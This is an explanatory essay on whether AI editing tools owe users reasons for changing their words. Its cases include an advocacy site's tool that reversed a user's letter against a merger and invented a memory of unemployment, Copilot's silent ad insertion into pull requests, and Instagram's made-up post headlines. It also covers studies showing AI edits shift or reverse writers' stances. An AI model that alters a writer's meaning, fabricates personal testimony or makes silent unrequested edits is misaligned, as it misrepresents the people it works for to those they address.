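# Whether AI systems that alter users' content owe them reasons

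## AI editing tools and what a writer might be owed

AI editing tools correct, rewrite or draft text that a person (here called the writer) then sends or publishes under their own name. Phones, word processors, email programs and campaign websites now include them, and many run on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives. Their changes range from a single comma to the whole position a text takes. Courts, licensing offices and other public bodies have long had to give reasons for decisions that affect people. A similar demand could apply here: whoever changes a writer's words should tell the writer why. Whether it applies depends on what sort of change the tool made, what an explanation would consist of, and who would have to give it.

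### A letter about a merger

In August 2026 a nonprofit about two months old, Neighbors for Strong Communities, began texting Californians about Paramount Skydance's attempt to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued to block the purchase. The texts asked people to write to him about the thousands of jobs California would lose if Paramount carried out a reported threat to move away. The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026) covered the campaign and its critics' suspicion that it was "astroturf", meaning corporate lobbying disguised as a popular movement. The group denies this and will not name its donors.

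The group's website also offered help with the writing. In *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’*, Antell (2026) describes using it on August 20. Rachel Antell, an archival producer for documentaries who opposed the merger, typed a fourteen-word sentence thanking Bonta for "working to BLOCK THE MERGER and save media jobs." Moments later, a draft letter to Bonta arrived in Antell's inbox with Antell's name, email address and ZIP code. It included the line "I remember a time when finding consistent work felt impossible" and ended by urging Bonta to "drop your opposition" to the merger.

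The tool had reversed Antell's stance (the position a text takes for or against a claim, and how strongly). It had also made up a memory. The web form suggested describing a time of lost work or money trouble, and when Antell didn't describe one, the tool added one.

Tanner Kelly speaks for Neighbors for Strong Communities and, according to Antell, founded Influent, the AI vendor whose software produces the letters. Citing Variety, Antell reports that Kelly told critics the letters are "AI-assisted" rather than AI-generated, and that the software helps people tell their "real" stories. The Intercept confirms that Kelly is a director and spokesperson of the group, and quotes Kelly's statement that the campaign operates independently of Paramount. Its article covers the text messages, not the letter tool, so the only source here for the "AI-assisted" defense is Antell's account of Variety's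 reporting. Antell concedes that senders could review a message before delivering it.

The review step offers some protection, since nothing could reach Bonta until Antell pressed Send. But it relies on the user to catch a reversal, and the user has the least reason to expect one. Antell held a firm view and had typed only one sentence, partly in capitals, which made a reversal easier to notice. Someone who had typed three rambling paragraphs about rent and layoffs might skim a fluent draft and miss the request at the end. Calling the letter "AI-assisted" is a weaker defense, because software that turns fourteen words into a letter arguing the opposite has not assisted with those words in any ordinary sense.

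In a follow-up piece for The Contrarian, Antell reports an email in which Kelly admitted that the episode had "uncovered something that should not have happened" and promised stronger safeguards against "inventing or inferring personal details about a participant". That response covers the made-up memory but not obviously the reversed conclusion. Kelly also wrote that the group takes clear positions, and objected that Antell had knowingly fed a contrary answer into an advocacy campaign to see how the system would react. The objection is partly fair, because Antell knew what the campaign wanted, but it does not explain why the tool wrote a letter when it could have declined. An earlier campaign by the same group, in Knoxville, Tennessee, apparently worked more like that. One resident said that people who opposed surveillance cameras got no letter, while answers in favor produced a message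 that went straight to the county commission.

The merger tool now appears to be offline. The states settled the lawsuit with Paramount on September 21, according to *States settle suit over Paramount-Warner merger, clearing key hurdle for $81B deal* (Grantham-Philips and Sisak, 2026).

### Five kinds of alteration

Most of what AI tools do to people's text is much more routine than this. The cases can be sorted by what the writer asked for and by whether the change happens before or after the writer sends or publishes the text.

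A **requested correction** is the narrowest kind of alteration. Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve, and summarize content on Mac* lists a Proofread command that checks a selected passage for grammar and spelling mistakes. A writer who asks for proofreading has agreed only to have errors corrected, and the result should be judged by that request.

A **requested rewrite** lets the tool change more of the text. The same menu has a Rewrite command with Friendly, Professional and Concise settings, plus a box for describing some other change. A writer who clicks Concise has little reason to object to a shorter text, but may not have agreed to lose a particular reservation in the third paragraph. Researchers have begun to measure how often rewriting changes meaning as well as style.

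A **draft from notes** is longer than the notes, so the tool has to add material of its own. Apple's Compose command sends the writer's description to ChatGPT, and if ChatGPT prompts for more details, the writer can provide them or continue without adding any. Who thought up the details doesn't matter in Apple's own example, a bedtime story about a girl and a caterpillar, but it matters a good deal in a letter that offers personal testimony to a public official.

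Advocacy software applies the same technique to politics. Legisletter's *Association Advocacy* tells prospective clients that "your policy team sets the talking points" while each member adds a personal perspective, and advertises an average of 90 seconds from click to submitted letter. CiviClick's *An AI-Powered Content Boom Is Coming to Advocacy* describes a client starting with a default message or document, which the AI uses to work out how to address each target. This isn't underhand in itself. People have signed form letters for generations, and they can tell from reading one that it is a form letter. The merger letter is similar, except that Antell's notes contradicted the client's message and the letter followed the client's message instead.

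A **silent edit** is a change that the writer did not ask for and was not shown. In March 2026, a coworker of the Australian developer Zach Manson used Copilot, an AI assistant from the code-hosting site GitHub, to fix a typo in one of Manson's pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, each with a written description). Copilot fixed the typo but also added a line advertising Raycast, a productivity app (TechSpot, 2026). A search found more than 11,000 pull requests with nearly identical lines. That figure probably overstates how many people's words Copilot altered, because Copilot was already adding similar lines to pull requests it had opened itself.

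A **platform change** happens after a user submits text, or when a site shows it to others. In December 2025, 404 Media's *Instagram Is Generating Inaccurate SEO Bait for Your Posts* revealed that Instagram was writing headlines for users' posts, without their knowledge, for display in Google's search results. According to Engadget's *Instagram is generating SEO-bait headlines for its users' posts*, Engadget editor Sam Chapman had posted about Bloomhunter, a board game Chapman made, and the generated description called it Floramino, the name of someone else's game. The headlines sit in the page's code, where the person who posted would never see them. Google has run a similar experiment on news headlines. "It feels almost like all control is being taken away," Shelby Blackley, who manages search strategy at The Athletic, told Columbia Journalism Review (2026).

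A single text can undergo more than one of these. Manson's coworker asked for a correction and got one, along with a silent edit. The merger letter was not strictly a silent edit, since Antell had the whole draft on screen before anything went out. The distinction is less clear in longer documents, because a writer who gets back ten pages with forty unmarked changes has seen the new text without seeing what changed.

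### How a language model produces an edit

A language model receives the writer's words and any instructions as a single stretch of text. It then generates a new version one word or part of a word at a time, each time picking a likely continuation of everything that came before. It often rewrites the whole passage even to change one word, so a sentence the writer wanted to keep survives only if the model reproduces it. The deployer, the organization that offers the tool to users, can add its own instructions to the same text where the writer can't see them. An instruction such as "always end by asking for a settlement" can then override what the writer typed.

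An instruction of that sort would explain the merger letter, and Antell suspects something like it, calling the conclusion "seemingly set before you type a word". The suspicion is reasonable, but the letter alone cannot prove it, because a faulty template could have produced the same draft. Antell acknowledges in a follow-up that the invented stories may have come from a coding error.

### Notice, change record, causal explanation, justification

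The word "reasons" only loosely describes what Antell or Manson might have wanted from the companies involved. A writer could ask for four different things, and a company could supply any one of them while withholding the rest.

Notice means telling the writer that the tool made a change. On its own it can be nearly useless. In an October post on Apple's support forum, *how do I see the changes proposed by AI writing tools?*, wyvern-eater (2025) complained that checking a proofread text meant reading every word with the original open in another window. The user knew that the software had altered the text, having asked it to, but could not find out where. Bare notice can still be useful after the fact. Antell's follow-up called on Neighbors for Strong Communities to email everyone who had used the letter tool and suggest that they check what it had written for them.

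A change record shows exactly what the tool added, removed or replaced. An earlier version of Apple's guide describes one for the Proofread command, with a glowing line under every change, a button for switching between the old and new text, and another for reverting. It also mentions "an explanation for each change", but the underlining would show the changes without one. A record can also exist without notice, as in the many shared documents that store every edit in a version history, whether or not anybody tells the writer to look.

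A causal explanation describes what actually led the system to make the change. GitHub gave one for the advertisement in Manson's text. Martin Woodward, its vice president of developer relations, traced the problem to a new feature that let people call Copilot into any pull request by mentioning it. Windows Central (2026) reports that the company blamed a fault in its programming logic. Neither statement gives a reason to think the advertisement belonged there. The near-identical wording across thousands of pull requests suggests that ordinary software inserted a fixed line. If so, the language model had no part in the decision, and a developer who asked it for its reasons would not have learned why the advertisement was added.

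A justification is a reason offered to show that a change is right, whether or not that reason caused the change. Meta, which owns Instagram, told Engadget that AI-written titles help people "better understand the content that was shared". When the company said this, users had received neither notice nor a change record, and the statement does not explain how Bloomhunter became Floramino. It also tries to justify only the practice of writing titles, not that particular text, which would be hard to defend.

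A causal explanation of a change can be true even if the change was bad, but a justification can be weak or strong, and the person who offers it can reconsider. Tim Rogers, the product manager for Copilot, first said the tips were there to help developers learn new ways of using the tool. He then conceded, according to TechSpot, that letting Copilot change pull requests written by people "was the wrong judgment call". This withdrew his justification but did not affect the explanation of how the line got into Manson's text.

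### Four short cases

The table applies the definitions to four changes. The first three are invented. The last follows the merger letter and assumes, for the sake of the example, that Antell's suspicion about the instructions is correct.

| Change | Notice | Change record | Causal explanation | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comma moves inside a closing quotation mark | "We made one punctuation change" | The comma, marked in its old and new places | The deployer set the tool to American punctuation | American publishers put the comma there |
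| "The drug causes liver damage" becomes "may cause" | "We adjusted one claim" | "causes" struck out, "may cause" inserted | The deployer's instructions forbid flat medical claims | The study the writer cites found only a correlation |
| "That idiot the minister" becomes "the minister" | "We removed a phrase" | "That idiot" struck out | A civility rule flagged the word | An official is likelier to read on |
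| Thanks for fighting a merger become a plea to stop | "We prepared your message" | The typed words beside the finished letter | The campaign's instructions fixed the conclusion | See below |

A routine comma correction seems to need very little explanation, since anyone can look up the convention behind it and hardly any writer would care what had happened inside the software. But moving a comma can also change what a sentence means. "If you can call on Friday, we will decide" puts the call on Friday, and moving the comma back two words makes Friday the day of the decision. A change record would show both edits as one small mark in a new place, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to how much the writer is owed for it.

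In the case of the softened claim, the cause of the edit may differ from its justification. Suppose the deployer banned flat medical claims to satisfy its lawyers. If the evidence is thin, "may cause" is still the better wording, which justifies the edit even though the state of the evidence played no part in producing it. That justification is enough for a writer who only wants to decide whether to accept the edit, but one who wants to know whose interests the tool serves needs to know the cause.

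Real edits can soften a text by changing more than one verb. heise online's *Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI* (2026) describes a headline in which a reviewer reported that an AI tool sold for "cheating on everything" had not helped them cheat on anything. Google's AI cut the headline down to the tool's slogan. Every remaining word came from the original, so a change record would have shown just a few deleted words. A reader would have had to understand the sentence to see that deleting them removed the criticism.

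Removing an insult often changes only the tone of a text. The sentence about the minister's plan makes the same claim with or without "that idiot", but deleting "liar" would also remove an accusation of fact. Whether the tool should remove an insult also depends on what the writer requested. A writer who selects Professional has more or less asked for the removal, so the setting both explains and justifies it. Selecting Proofread doesn't make that request, because "idiot" is not a spelling error.

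A writer can receive notice and still not learn that a tool has reversed their conclusion. The merger site told Antell that it was "using what you shared to prepare a personalized message", but gave no hint that the message would say the opposite. The change record is more informative, although it suits proofreading better than drafting. When a tool expands fourteen words into a letter, almost everything in the letter counts as an addition, so the reversal is easy to miss among the harmless additions.

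Justifying an edit is harder than justifying the opinion it adds, because the company has to show that the change was right to make in that person's text. Neighbors for Strong Communities could argue that the merger would save jobs, and its arguments might even be good. They would justify supporting the merger, but not writing that support into a letter from Antell, who had just thanked Bonta for opposing it.

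### Who could owe the reasons

The model, the deployer or the provider might each seem to owe the writer an answer. The provider makes the AI model or system, and the deployer makes it available to users and sets its instructions.

A model can generate a sentence of reasons in the same second as the edit, for millions of writers at once, which no customer service department could do. But such self-explanations (a model's own statements of why it produced an output) are often unreliable. A model is also badly placed to owe anybody anything, because it cannot rewrite the deployer's instructions, pay compensation or take up a complaint the following week. It makes more sense to treat the model as a means by which a company might deliver reasons, and to look for the duty to give them among the companies.

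For the merger letter, the deployer was Neighbors for Strong Communities. It chose the cause and ran the site, so it could say what the letters were for and why they should end as they did. It may not have known why a draft contained a memory of unemployment, if no instruction called for one. Influent supplied the software and counts as a provider. If Influent rented its language model from a larger company, that company is also a provider. It could test how the model behaves, but it might not know that a campaign about a film studio was using it.

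When one company supplies an editing tool and another supplies its model, each may hold only part of the answer. GitHub both built Copilot and offered it to developers, which helps explain how its managers could give the cause and purpose of the advertisements so soon after the complaints. With the Compose command on a Mac, however, Apple supplies the menu and OpenAI supplies the model. A writer who wanted to know why a composed paragraph was more cautious than the notes might need Apple to disclose what its software sent along with the request, and OpenAI to investigate what the model did with it.

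## How much AI editing changes what people say

The merger letter came from an advocacy group with a cause to promote. Ordinary editing tools have no such cause, and if they reliably preserved a writer's meaning, a duty to explain edits would rarely matter outside the occasional scandal. In 2026, several research groups tested whether language models preserve meaning when they edit. Most found that the models change more than the wording, although the size of the change depends heavily on the model, the topic and how the change is measured.

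### Essays written and revised with AI

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five, chosen at random, wrote without AI. The other 55 could use gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, however they liked. Twenty-eight of these generated less than 40% of their text with it, including 12 who generated none. The other 27 relied on it heavily, and the share of their essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI.

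That figure is a relative increase, not a rise of 68.9 percentage points, and it rests on 27 essays that another language model, gpt-4o, sorted into for, against and neutral. The researchers assigned access to the AI at random, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them, in which case some of their essays would have been neutral anyway. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem, but it would dilute any effect of heavy use.

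The writers had no such choice in a second experiment. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students drafted essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, with instructions ranging from expanding the essay to correcting only its grammar, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own. They compared meanings using embeddings, lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that similar passages end up close together. The students' revisions moved their essays a short way in many different directions. The models' revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only grammar.

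One of claude-haiku's grammar edits reversed a student's reasoning. The student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. In the edited version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but the conclusion is still that America is not ready. The edit also removed "perhaps." The original clause had no grammatical error.

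The models had also seen the expert's comments, which dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, so this was not a pure test of proofreading. But the researchers report that the comments reduced the drift. The claim that models often changed a student's conclusion is weaker, because it comes from a qualitative reading of the essays rather than a count.

### Changes of style and changes of meaning

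Embeddings respond to tone and vocabulary as well as meaning, so a large shift may only mean that an essay has become more formal. *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) used a very similar embedding program and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all leading models in early 2026, rewrote 300 personal stories. Average similarity between originals and rewrites ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 across the models, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen takes this as confirmation that the rewriting mostly changed the form and left the content alone.

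Both results can be true, because a rewritten story can be much closer to its original than to a stranger's story and still be further from it than any revision the author would have made. Neither comparison is good at detecting when an edit reverses a claim. "The benefits outweigh the risks" and "the risks outweigh the benefits" contain the same words, and an embedding program would probably place them close together.

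Van Nuenen's study focused on style, measured through 13 features such as word length and comma frequency. All three models changed each feature in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%, while the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller.

In a personal story, some of these changes affect what the narrator seems to be saying. The models cut words like "because" and added phrases of hindsight like "looking back", which made people in the middle of a crisis sound as if they had already come to terms with it. One storyteller described messaging a stranger with a worrying screen name. Claude, which had been told to preserve the author's voice, added the sentence "Something inside me shifted." The storyteller never reported that feeling, though it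 is a smaller invention than the memory of unemployment in the merger letter. No readers took part in the study, so it doesn't show how many of the changes they would notice.

### Which way the edits lean

A more direct test is to score the position a text takes before and after editing. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* with nine models from five families, eight of them open-weight (anyone can download and run them) and the ninth OpenAI's proprietary gpt-5.6-luna. The researchers asked the models to improve old Twitter posts on six topics, including feminism, abortion and Donald Trump, and to turn one-sentence arguments on eight topics into new posts. Every request included an instruction to keep "the user's voice and meaning". Some requests were for a more polished post and others for a more engaging one, and asking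 for engagement arguably invites a model to strengthen the point.

The scores run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor). For each topic, the researchers built five classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Each one compares a post's embedding with the average embedding of posts people had labeled as for and against, and returns its confidence that the post is in favor. The post's final score is the average of the five results, weighted toward the more accurate classifiers. The bias of an edit is the edited post's score minus the original's.

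A higher score therefore means that a post is easier to recognize as favorable, not necessarily that it is more favorable. One person's post, with the hashtag #feminist, said that wanting to improve the world for everybody apparently "makes me ugly", and it scored 0.70. A Llama model rewrote it as a proud declaration of support for equality, which scored 0.97. Part of that increase may be because the rewrite removed the irony.

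Edits by Google's gemma-3-12b-it leaned, on average, towards "in favor" on five of the six Twitter topics and against on the sixth, atheism. The five included both Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, so the lean does not follow a party line. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, although a few combinations of model and topic had no clear bias.

These averages exclude posts whose position the model completely reversed, on the assumption that a user would be unlikely to share one. Tsirtsis and colleagues report the reversals separately, and the table shows them for gemma-3-12b-it and gpt-5.6-luna. For the rows on gun control and the death penalty, the model was asked to draft a post from a single sentence; for the others, it was asked to improve an existing post.

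| Topic | Gemma: against → in favor | Gemma: in favor → against | Luna: against → in favor | Luna: in favor → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

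On the death penalty, all nine models changed support into opposition far more often than the reverse. On atheism, gpt-5.6-luna was the only model that changed opposition into support more often than the reverse, and the difference was slight.

Some reversals seem to happen because the model misses sarcasm. One post called ice cracking in the summer "SO ALARMING" and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model removed the sarcasm and produced an earnest warning tagged #ClimateAction. This fault is different from political bias, but it is no better for the person whose name is on the post.

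Some evidence suggests that the models' own leanings also affect their edits. When Tsirtsis and colleagues prompted the models for a statement on each topic, the opinions in those statements correlated moderately with the direction of the edits (r = 0.41). Atheism was again an exception, because the models wrote favorably about it when prompted but tended to edit against it. A general tendency toward warm, uplifting language might explain this, since it would help both presidential candidates and suit posts about faith, but this is a guess.

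The combined classifiers used for scoring labeled about 87% of the Twitter posts correctly, and only 82% of those on feminism. Random mistakes should produce reversals in both directions, so they can't easily explain a gap as wide as that between 60.8% and 0.4%. A systematic mistake could explain it if polished prose resembles favorable posts. But when the researchers told Gemma to take increasingly conservative viewpoints, its lean in favor of abortion weakened and then reversed, which suggests that the scores track opinion rather than polish. Human readers would settle the question better, and the researchers recommend using them.

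The results have also changed as the study has grown. *AI writing tools don't always preserve meaning* (Price, 2026) described an earlier version with four open models, in which Alibaba's Qwen3-8B stayed largely neutral. In the current version, the same model turned 30% of the posts against feminism into posts supporting it, and only 1.3% the other way.

The improvement task imitates a feature that LinkedIn offered its users for more than two years. On July 30, 2026, LinkedIn announced that it was replacing the "enhance your post" tool with one that proofreads posts without changing the user's voice, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*. The announcement was part of a campaign against low-quality AI content and did not mention shifts in political stance. A proofreading tool should alter less, but the students' essays are a reason to test whether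 it does.

### One line in X's instructions

Bias can also come from the company that deploys a model. X has a button called "Explain this post", which uses the AI model Grok to give readers background on posts. It doesn't change a post's wording, but it affects how readers understand the post. Because X publishes the instructions behind the button, Tsirtsis and colleagues could rebuild and experiment with it.

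Researchers asked Grok to explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Every explanation contained three claims, and GPT-5.4 sorted the resulting 1,170 claims by stance. The share of claims supporting the post's position was 35% for pro-choice posts and more than half for pro-life posts. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the gap at 24 percentage points, with a plausible range from 9 to 38.

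X's instructions contain four guidelines for a good explanation. The researchers removed each in turn, and only one clearly affected the gap: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." ("Based" is online slang that praises people for ignoring fashionable opinion.) Adding this guideline to the other three widened the gap by about 20 points. Without it, the remaining bias was too small to tell apart from zero.

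This is unusually good causal evidence because the researchers changed one sentence and observed the result. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so someone who only read the instructions would have had trouble predicting its effect. However, the audit covers only 78 posts from 2016 on a single topic, and another AI model sorted them.

### How a small lean could spread

If millions of people use the same tool, a slight bias in its edits could affect more than the edited posts. To explore this, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a 1990 mathematical model of how people influence each other's opinions. Everyone starts with an opinion between 0 and 1. In each round, a person's new opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions they see from people they follow. The weight on the starting opinion is their stubbornness, λ, and the remaining weight,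 1 − λ, goes to the opinions they see. In the adapted version, people see each other's opinions only after an AI tool has edited them.

In the simplest version, the tool pulls every opinion towards a fixed point, ν:

edited opinion = m × original opinion + (1 − m) × ν

Here m is the share of the original opinion that survives editing, and ν is the opinion the tool pulls posts towards. If m is 0.8, ν is 0.7 and the average opinion starts at 0.4, one round of editing makes the average look like 0.46, a shift of 0.06. Readers move a little towards what they see and then write their own posts, which the tool also edits. The shift keeps growing until people's attachment to their starting opinions balances the pull.

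If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the final shift in the average equals the shift from a single edit multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.8, this is 0.7 / 0.44, or about 1.6. The average opinion in the example therefore ends up just under 0.50, not at 0.46.

The multiplier can be less than 1. If stubbornness rises to 0.6 and m stays the same, the multiplier falls to about 0.6, so the network dampens the bias. The multiplier is largest when the editing is lightest. As m approaches 1, the multiplier for λ = 0.3 rises towards 2.3, but the shift it multiplies shrinks towards zero, so a large multiplier can go with a tiny change in opinion.

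The most striking number in the study is a final shift up to 8.9 times as large as the average shift from one edit. Price gives the figure as 9.2, which comes from the earlier version. Both numbers come from computer simulations, not from observing users. The researchers took a real map of about 81,000 Twitter accounts and the links between them, but made up each account's opinion and stubbornness. They assumed that 60% of users had Gemma edit everything they posted, and ran the simulation for 100 rounds using editing patterns from their experiments. Real people skip posts, argue with them and get news from elsewhere. The simulation is a good reason to take small, consistent biases seriously, but we can't use it to predict how far any actual population would move.

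### Milder or stronger opinions

Heavy AI use was associated with more neutral essays about money, but in other experiments models made opinions stronger. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a debating proposition and one of five positions, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument. A fresh copy of the same model then read the argument and picked the position it expressed. Across 112 propositions and 100 repetitions, no model recovered the original position more than 70% of the time under the standard instructions, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

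This is a strict test, because reading "agree" as "agree strongly" counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 made this mistake far more often than any other. It recovered "agree strongly" 99.6% of the time but plain "agree" only 14.7% of the time. It reversed a position in about 2% of all cases. Asking GPT-5.4 to check its own work and giving it more time to reason raised its overall score from 59% to 78%.

Liu and colleagues tried to tell whether failures arose in the writing or the reading by asking nine people to read 100 arguments about whether to abandon the use of AI. GPT-5.4 had written the arguments without a person's draft. When the assigned position was "agree", most of the readers took all 20 arguments to disagree, so the writing was at fault. When it was "disagree", the readers saw ordinary disagreement, as assigned, but the model saw strong disagreement. This check covers only one proposition,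 which may not be typical.

Some texts become milder and others stronger, perhaps because the model is given the writer's opinion in some cases and not in others. People writing about money could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, which may well lead the model to write a hedged one. In the debating experiment, the model had a definite position to defend. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

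Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used human readers instead of automatic scoring in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. In their main experiment, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions as a rating, a list of reasons and a full paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another paragraph from one of these, which the participant could edit until it reflected their opinion. More than 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them.

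Readers rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. They also found the paragraphs clearer and much more informative, and thought the writers were better educated. The effects were smaller but still present when the model had a full paragraph to work from.

A modest increase in how extreme writers seem could still matter. In a follow-up experiment, AI-assisted paragraphs shifted readers' opinions by 1.4 points more than paragraphs that people wrote alone. Most of that difference came from the paragraphs in which the AI had most changed how the writer came across. Paragraphs in which it had changed this only a little were not significantly more persuasive than those people wrote alone.

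These comparisons use the writer's own paragraph as the standard, which is reasonable but open to dispute, because some people write less forcefully than they feel. Writers preferred the AI paragraph in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own had. Yet the same writers mostly disliked the idea of an AI making their political views seem more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average.

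### Newer models and longer documents

Better models may solve part of the problem. In the experiments on social media posts, gpt-5.6-luna reversed far fewer positions than Gemma on most topics, though it still turned a fifth of the arguments against gun control into arguments for it. But in the debating experiment, GPT-5.4 did worse than the older GPT-4.1, which recovered 69% of positions. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

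Errors can also build up over repeated edits. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test of 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 fields, from computer code to music notation. After 20 rounds, three leading models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4) had damaged an average of 25% of a document's content. The errors were rare but serious, and nothing alerted the user to them, so they are hard to find by skimming. The test did not measure whether the opinions in a document survived.

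### Whether writers catch the changes

Few studies have looked at whether writers notice what a tool has changed, and the available evidence is discouraging. In the British experiment, writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. Heavy users in the trial about money and happiness rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

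Röttger and colleagues tried three remedies. In one experiment, some writers had to click through a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly help either. The third remedy was to generate several paragraphs and choose the one that a specially trained program predicted would come closest to the writer's stance. This cut the added extremity by 55%, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI's paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. The paragraphs had also become less clear and less confident, and writers liked clarity and confidence.

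The stakes were low for these writers, and someone sending a letter to an employer or a court would probably read more carefully. The warning also described only what AI tends to do in general, without showing people which sentences went further than what they had written.

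## Why the law makes institutions give reasons

An explanation of a particular change would give a writer more useful information than a general warning about AI. People have long demanded such explanations from governments, and administrative law, which controls how public bodies use their powers, often requires officials to give them. Courts mostly defend this duty by its results. Reasons give people something to contest, help catch mistakes and help keep officials within the powers the rules grant them. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, calls these grounds instrumental and argues that they leave out the most important one.

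### Something to answer

In the late 1960s, twenty New Yorkers went to court because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a hearing. Juan DeJesus had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, but he denied using drugs. Altagracia Guzman risked losing hers for not helping the city sue her estranged husband, and she argued that the policy did not apply to her situation. Both needed to know the officials' reason before they could answer it. If DeJesus had been told only that his payments would stop, he would naturally have tried to prove that he was poor, even though nobody doubted it.

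In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, required officials to tell welfare recipients in advance why they meant to stop their payments, and to give them an effective chance to respond. It said the official who made the decision should also state the reasons and evidence for it, though not in a full legal opinion.

New York City was sending recipients a letter with reasons at least seven days in advance, and the Court found nothing wrong with the content of that notice. The procedure failed because recipients could not put their case in person to the official who made the final decision, or question the witnesses against them. So reasons alone don't make a decision contestable. Someone with the power to change the decision also has to hear the objection before it takes effect. If an AI tool reversed a letter's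 conclusion and explained why only after the letter had gone out, the writer would understand the change too late to stop it.

European law imposes a similar duty. Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, as published by the European Union (2012), sets out a right to good administration that includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for its decisions". The article binds the Union's own institutions and agencies, not private software companies. Craig explains in the legal commentary *Article 41* that a separate general principle of EU law extends the duty to national authorities when they act within the scope of that law.

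A reason can also save someone the expense of a pointless court case. In 1987 the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on the case of Georges Heylens, a Belgian football coach whose diploma the French authorities had refused to recognize. In a passage Mashaw quotes, the court said that workers in this position must be able to decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether there is any point in going to court.

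### Finding mistakes

Officials who have to explain a decision may notice an error while they are still writing. Craig calls this "always a salutary exercise", but it would take experiments to show whether officials decide better when they have to give reasons. The court cases show the benefit to a reviewer more clearly.

In one early European case, Germany asked the Commission for permission to import 450,000 hectolitres of wine at an old, lower rate of duty. The Commission allowed 100,000, explaining that European producers already had ample wine and that the full quota would seriously disturb the market. In 1963 the Court of Justice found this too vague, because the Commission had not specified the size of the surplus or made clear why the market would suffer. The Commission may well have been right, but Germany couldn't check whether supplies were "ample" the way it could have checked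 a figure against production records.

A missing explanation can also reveal that an institution failed to consider something. In the early 1980s, the US agency for car safety scrapped a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It had concluded that the automatic belts manufacturers planned to install would be too easy to detach. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the decision because the agency had not considered amending the rule, for instance by requiring airbags. The agency had "submitted no reasons at all" on that alternative, in the words Mashaw quotes.

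Both cases suggest that a reason helps to correct errors only if it is specific enough to be shown wrong. If an editing tool says it changed a sentence because the cited study found only a correlation, the writer can open the study and check, whereas a reason such as "improved clarity" gives the writer nothing to look up.

Under the standard European formula, which Craig quotes, reasons must make the institution's thinking clear, but courts do not require them to cover everything. How much detail they need depends on the measure, its context and people's interest in an explanation. A decision that departs from earlier practice needs more detail than a routine one.

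### Power and the rules behind it

An official can take away a taxi license only because a law allows it, and only on the grounds in that law. If the official gives no reason, the driver can't tell a lawful decision from a favor to a rival firm. A stated reason connects the decision to a rule, so other people can see whether the official has stayed within the limits that make the power legitimate. A decision can still be unlawful when the official gives a reason for it.

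The duty to give reasons can matter even when the decision is sensible. Craig reports that in a 1987 case about tariff preferences, the Court of Justice annulled a measure adopted by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. It did so partly because the Council had not specified the measure's legal basis, meaning the part of the treaty that allowed it to set the tariffs.

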